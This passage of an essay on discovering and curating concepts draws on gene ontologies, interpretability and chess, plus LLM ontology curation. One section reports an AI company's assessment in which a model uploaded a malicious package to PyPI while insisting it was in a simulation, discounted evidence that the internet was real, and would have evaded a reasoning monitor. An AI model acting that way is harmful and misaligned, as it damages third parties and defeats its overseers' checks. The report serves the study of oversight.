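There is some experimental evidence that a system can find the candidates and leave the choice to a person. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. Their algorithm examined 50 of the new levels, without receiving any rewards there, and produced two candidate goals that matched these descriptions. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. Another showed a person an image for each goal and pursued the one the person chose. They tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

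| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| average of both goals | 65.4% |
| goal chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The answer to a single question improved results about as much as moving from the ordinary agent to one that averaged both goals. This supports weighing candidate goals and asking when an answer is easy to get. But the experiment covered only one game with two candidate goals, one of which was right, and the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it found them. The company's researchers expect later versions to choose the right goal without asking, but this experiment did not test that.

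The question was also easy to answer, because people already know the difference between a coin and the right-hand side of a screen. A doctor who had never heard of A and B could not have answered the same kind of question about the drug. The system would have needed the test, or a record of which patients got worse.

### When a system explains away the evidence

All of these policies except keeping the old concept depend on a reason for doubt, either a person's warning or one of the tests for detecting a mismatch. A system may have such evidence and still carry on. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined how its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

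The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public software library, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

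In this case, "simulation" and "real internet" were sound concepts, but the model had been given a false statement about which one applied. A better concept scheme would not have helped. However, a system could discount evidence against a concept in the same way, especially if taking that evidence seriously would mean stopping work.

Anthropic also found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. The hospital could similarly set a rule that suspends the drug after a certain number of kidney injuries, even if the system has an explanation for each one.

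## Can a model supply the missing concepts itself?

A rule that suspends a drug after several kidney injuries protects patients, but it doesn't reveal that the disease is really two conditions. Somebody or something has to propose conditions A and B before a system can weigh them. Biologists have used programs to propose concepts from raw data for more than a decade, and have checked some of the proposals against curated ontologies and new experiments.

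### Hierarchies built from data

In *A gene ontology inferred from molecular networks*, Dutkowski, Kramer and colleagues (2013) asked how much of the Gene Ontology a program could reconstruct from measurements of baker's yeast. They combined four networks of genes. One network links two genes if their proteins attach to each other, and another links them if they are active under the same conditions.

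The program arranged the genes in a tree by repeatedly joining two genes or groups into a larger group. It scored each join using the pairs with one gene from each side, and preferred joins where nearly all or nearly none of those pairs were linked. It then removed joins that did not improve the score, so a group could have more than two parts, and gave some groups a second parent. Finally, it matched groups to Gene Ontology terms by comparing their genes and their positions in the hierarchy.

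The resulting hierarchy, NeXO, matches 58 percent of the Gene Ontology's cellular component terms that apply to yeast genes, but only about a quarter of the terms in each of the other two branches. The cut-offs for two of the four networks favoured links between genes with similar Gene Ontology annotations, which could have made the match circular, but leaving those networks out gave much the same result. *Identifying Candida albicans Gene Networks Involved in Pathogenicity* describes a similar hierarchy for another yeast. That hierarchy recovered 71 percent of the cellular component terms and about a fifth of the terms in each of the other branches. Data of this kind seem to reveal a cell's physical structures better than the tasks it carries out.

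Later maps cover other systems. Kramer, Farré and colleagues (2017), in *Active Interaction Mapping Reveals the Hierarchical Organization of Autophagy*, mapped how yeast cells break down and recycle their own parts. Schaffer, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal cell maps as a foundation for structural and functional genomics*, mapped 5,147 proteins in a line of human bone cancer cells. They combined microscope images showing where each protein is in the cell with tests of which proteins attach to one another.

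| Map | Groups | Share already known |
|---|---|---|
| baker's yeast (NeXO) | 4,123 | 33% |
| *Candida albicans* | 1,366 | 76% |
| autophagy in yeast | 220 | about half |
| human cell | 275 | 15% closely, another 33% partly |

These shares depend on how similar two groups must be to count as the same. In the human map, a close match needs a Jaccard index of at least 0.5. If a group and a known complex have ten proteins each, they must have at least seven in common.

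A group that matches nothing in the Gene Ontology may be an artifact, because the same method would also build a hierarchy from noise. Dutkowski and colleagues therefore removed 5 percent of the links at random, rebuilt the hierarchy, and checked which groups reappeared. They also measured how densely each group's genes were linked. Of the roughly 2,800 unmatched NeXO groups, 449 had particularly strong support.

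### What experiments and curators confirmed

Some of the new groups belonged to the Golgi apparatus, which sorts and ships a cell's proteins. Dutkowski and colleagues took 73 Golgi genes and measured how yeast grew when it lacked both one of them and a second gene. Genes that work together should give similar results. In one new group, the average correlation between genes was 0.27, compared with 0.02 for random pairs. But the average for Golgi genes in general was 0.20, so a concept the Gene Ontology already had accounted for most of the agreement. The best evidence for something new was a single pair of genes in the group, whose results correlated at 0.84.

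The Gene Ontology's editor accepted two new terms from NeXO and corrected several links. One of the terms, "INO80 type complex", covers two molecular machines that rearrange the packaging of DNA. Biologists had already described this family and the corrected links in the literature, so they were new only to the ontology. The accepted changes did not include the new Golgi groups.

In the autophagy study, further experiments confirmed new roles for several proteins, including Gyp1, which acts at the site where autophagy begins. These results support the map only indirectly, because a protein can have the predicted role even if its group on the map is wrong.

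Schaffer and colleagues tested the groups by separating the contents of the same type of cell by size, since proteins in one assembly should come out together. This supported 89 of the 275 groups. The lack of support for the others is not strong evidence against them, because the test measured only 3,020 of the map's 5,147 proteins.

The researchers also compared the map with data from human kidney cells, where 155 of the 258 groups they could compare had significantly different patterns of attachment. A scheme built from one type of cell can therefore contain the same kind of mistake as the Gene Ontology's old link between Krebs cycle enzymes and mitochondria.

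### Useful groups and real kinds

Even a group that reappears in new data may not be the kind of group that matters for treatment. Suppose a hospital's program finds that patients who arrive at night die more often, and puts them in a group. The group predicts deaths well, perhaps for years. But if the cause is a shortage of night staff, the patients have no disease in common, and the group will stop predicting deaths once the hospital hires more night staff.

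Pitarch and colleagues separate classes, whose members share a molecular or evolutionary mechanism, from categories, which only help people organise what they know. They think the Gene Ontology contains both, and that clusters in experimental data can help tell them apart. Clustering alone is not enough, as the night patients show. Someone also has to change the suspected cause, for instance by adding staff, and check whether the group still appears.

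NeXO identified significant groups among the genes that yeast needs in 244 of 418 growth conditions, more than any branch of the Gene Ontology did. A researcher who only wants to know where to look next can use such a group without determining what its genes have in common.

### Concepts that a language model learned

Guide Labs' language model Steerling has about 100,000 concepts that it learned without labels, in addition to its named ones. To interpret one, the company lists the words that the concept makes most likely. If the words share a theme, someone can name the concept. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a sample of 50 and describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages.

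These concepts filled gaps in the list people gave the model, but people already had words for them. The examples also do not show how many of the learned concepts are this easy to read. Guide Labs scored all the learned concepts on how well their top words belong together and how distinct they are from other concepts. Most scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named concepts.

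The difference nearly vanished when another language model rated the concepts, with both types scoring about 7 to 8 out of 10 for crispness. But that model was given only each concept's top words and label, so its ratings could show whether the label fit the words, not what the concept did while Steerling generated text.

Guide Labs warns that anyone who searches a finished network for concepts faces a deeper problem, because the same internal state can be divided up in infinitely many ways. A position on a map works similarly. People can describe it by distances east and north, or by distances northeast and northwest, and both descriptions are exact. In general, if the columns of a matrix *E* are the concepts' lists of numbers and *c* contains their scores, then for any invertible matrix *R*

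*h* = *Ec* = (*ER*)(*R*⁻¹*c*)

The columns of *ER* are a different set of concepts that gives exactly the same state *h*. Researchers can narrow the choice by preferring sets in which only a few concepts are active at a time. Similarly, in a town whose streets all run northeast or northwest, most walks are easier to describe using those two directions. This favors short descriptions, but the shortest one may not use the concepts that matter to a doctor.

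Guide Labs builds the concepts into the model during training. This works for the named concepts, because human labels help fix what each one means. The learned concepts have no labels, so a second Steerling model trained from a different random start might learn different concepts from the same text.

### Teaching grandmasters

It is harder to interpret a concept that no person has yet. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a direction in the network's internal state, and searched for

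the *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ that meets the concept's constraints

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping this sum small sets most of those numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The constraints specify which positions or sequences of moves the concept has to fit. The method used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations as well as its network, so it could find concepts behind a whole plan and not just a single position.

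The researchers then kept only the concepts that were novel and teachable. A concept counted as novel if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games. It counted as teachable if it helped another AI program solve a task when that program didn't already have the concept.

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a kingside pawn with a rook and keep playing on that side, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying examples of AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters found its preferred moves more often than before.

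Four players are too few to estimate how large the effect would be for others, even other grandmasters. The study compared the players' results with their earlier ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It also measured whether they found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games. The researchers had removed concepts that another program could not learn, so the result cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

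It is also unclear how many of these concepts are new. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, and suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats an idea as relevant. A grandmaster already knows what it means to regroup pieces, but may not have known that this was the moment to do it. In a concept scheme, that gap is closer to a missing relation than to a missing concept.

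### Does a new concept need a new word?

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words for machine concepts. A familiar word brings its old meaning with it. If a coach calls AlphaZero's plan "regrouping", students will probably use the plan where human players usually regroup and miss the cases that made the concept worth teaching.

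The chess study used no new words and relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. This shows that experts do not always need a new word to learn a concept, but without one they have no short way to pass the concept on. Researchers could test the argument for new words by teaching the same examples to two groups of students, one with an invented word and the other with the nearest familiar word, and comparing how well each group recognises new cases.

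In NeXO, unfamiliar groups have only a number, such as NeXO:9763. Dutkowski and colleagues compare this to the way biologists number a newly found gene until they know what it does. Numbering avoids misleading names, but readers learn nothing about a group from its number. Pitarch and colleagues do not expect such ontologies to become widely used, because biologists value the Gene Ontology's informative names, even for terms that lack a clear molecular basis.

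Schaffer and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to suggest names for the groups in their human cell map, though people chose the final names. GPT-4 also rated its confidence in each suggestion from 0 to 1. The median was 0.92 for groups that closely matched a known one, 0.85 for undocumented groups and 0 for random sets of proteins, so the model did not simply invent a plausible name for any list. But it drew on what biologists had already written about the proteins. If most members of a group are known for repairing DNA, "DNA repair" is an obvious name, even if the group as a whole does something nobody has studied.

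### Language models as curators

Curators also have to decide how a finding fits existing concepts, and language models have become good at this. In *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, Balhoff and Lapp (2026) had five models express descriptions of animal anatomy, such as the backward curve of a tooth's crown, in ontology terms. Three trained curators had done the same task in an earlier study, and Balhoff and Lapp compared the models' results with annotations those curators had agreed on.

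All five models scored within the range of the human curators. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, beat two of the three people on most measures, though the most experienced curator scored clearly higher overall. Annotating each anatomical feature cost about $0.26 to $0.43 with these two models, compared with an estimated $7 to $54 for a person. Two smaller models that ran on a laptop failed to finish and sometimes invented identifiers. The reference annotations had been public since 2018, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

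However, the models did not have to identify missing concepts. In the original study, curators could request new terms when the ontologies lacked one they needed. Balhoff and Lapp used versions of the ontologies that already contained those additions, and they note that they did not test whether a model could do this part of the work.

*What Does an Ontology Catch? (2026)* describes a trial in which models wrote whole ontologies. Each worked from a summary of UniProt, a database of proteins, and software then used the ontologies to check database queries for mistakes. The researchers planted faults in some queries and left others correct:

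| Model that wrote the ontology | Faults caught | Correct queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.4% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9% | 61.0% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 queries are faulty. Claude's ontologies would flag about 153 queries, 60 of them faulty. DeepSeek's would flag about 620, 84 of them faulty, and with so many false alarms a person would soon stop reading the warnings.

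The ontologies also added less than their size suggests. Much of an ontology like this consists of rules about which types of thing a relation can connect, such as the rule that only a protein can have an amino acid sequence. In one set of three ontologies, every such rule already appeared in an ontology that software had extracted directly from the data. The model's contribution was statements that two classes share no members, and the number of these varied from 73 to 759 between attempts at the same task.

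Automatic checks can catch some bad proposals. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) proposes two checks for definitions that a language model has drafted. The first counts statements that software cannot match to known entities, and the second counts statements that contradict the rest of the ontology. Both are sensible for routine maintenance. But a definition of something truly new may have to mention other things that the ontology lacks, and the first check could then count those statements as errors.

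### Who should adopt a new concept?

If experts must approve every concept, they can reject definitions that are fluent but subtly wrong, as the more expert curators did in the Gene Ontology's own trial. But they are slow, and they most easily approve concepts the literature already supports. All the changes the Gene Ontology took from NeXO had that support, while hundreds of other well-supported groups were left out.

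Full automation would add those groups, along with the mistakes. Dutkowski and colleagues raise the intermediate possibility of creating the most robust terms automatically and marking them with a special evidence code. The mark matters because terms and links carry different risks. An unconnected provisional term does little harm if it turns out to be empty, but a false is_a link changes what every record below it implies, as happened with the serotonin graph. On present evidence, it makes sense to let programs create provisional terms freely and to leave the links to people.

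The hospital could treat its suspected second condition the same way. If a program finds that patients with a certain blood marker do badly on the drug, doctors could record "group 17" beside those patients' original diagnosis and order further tests, without first agreeing that they have a separate disease. If the pattern doesn't appear in the next year's patients, the doctors can withdraw the label and still have every original diagnosis on file.
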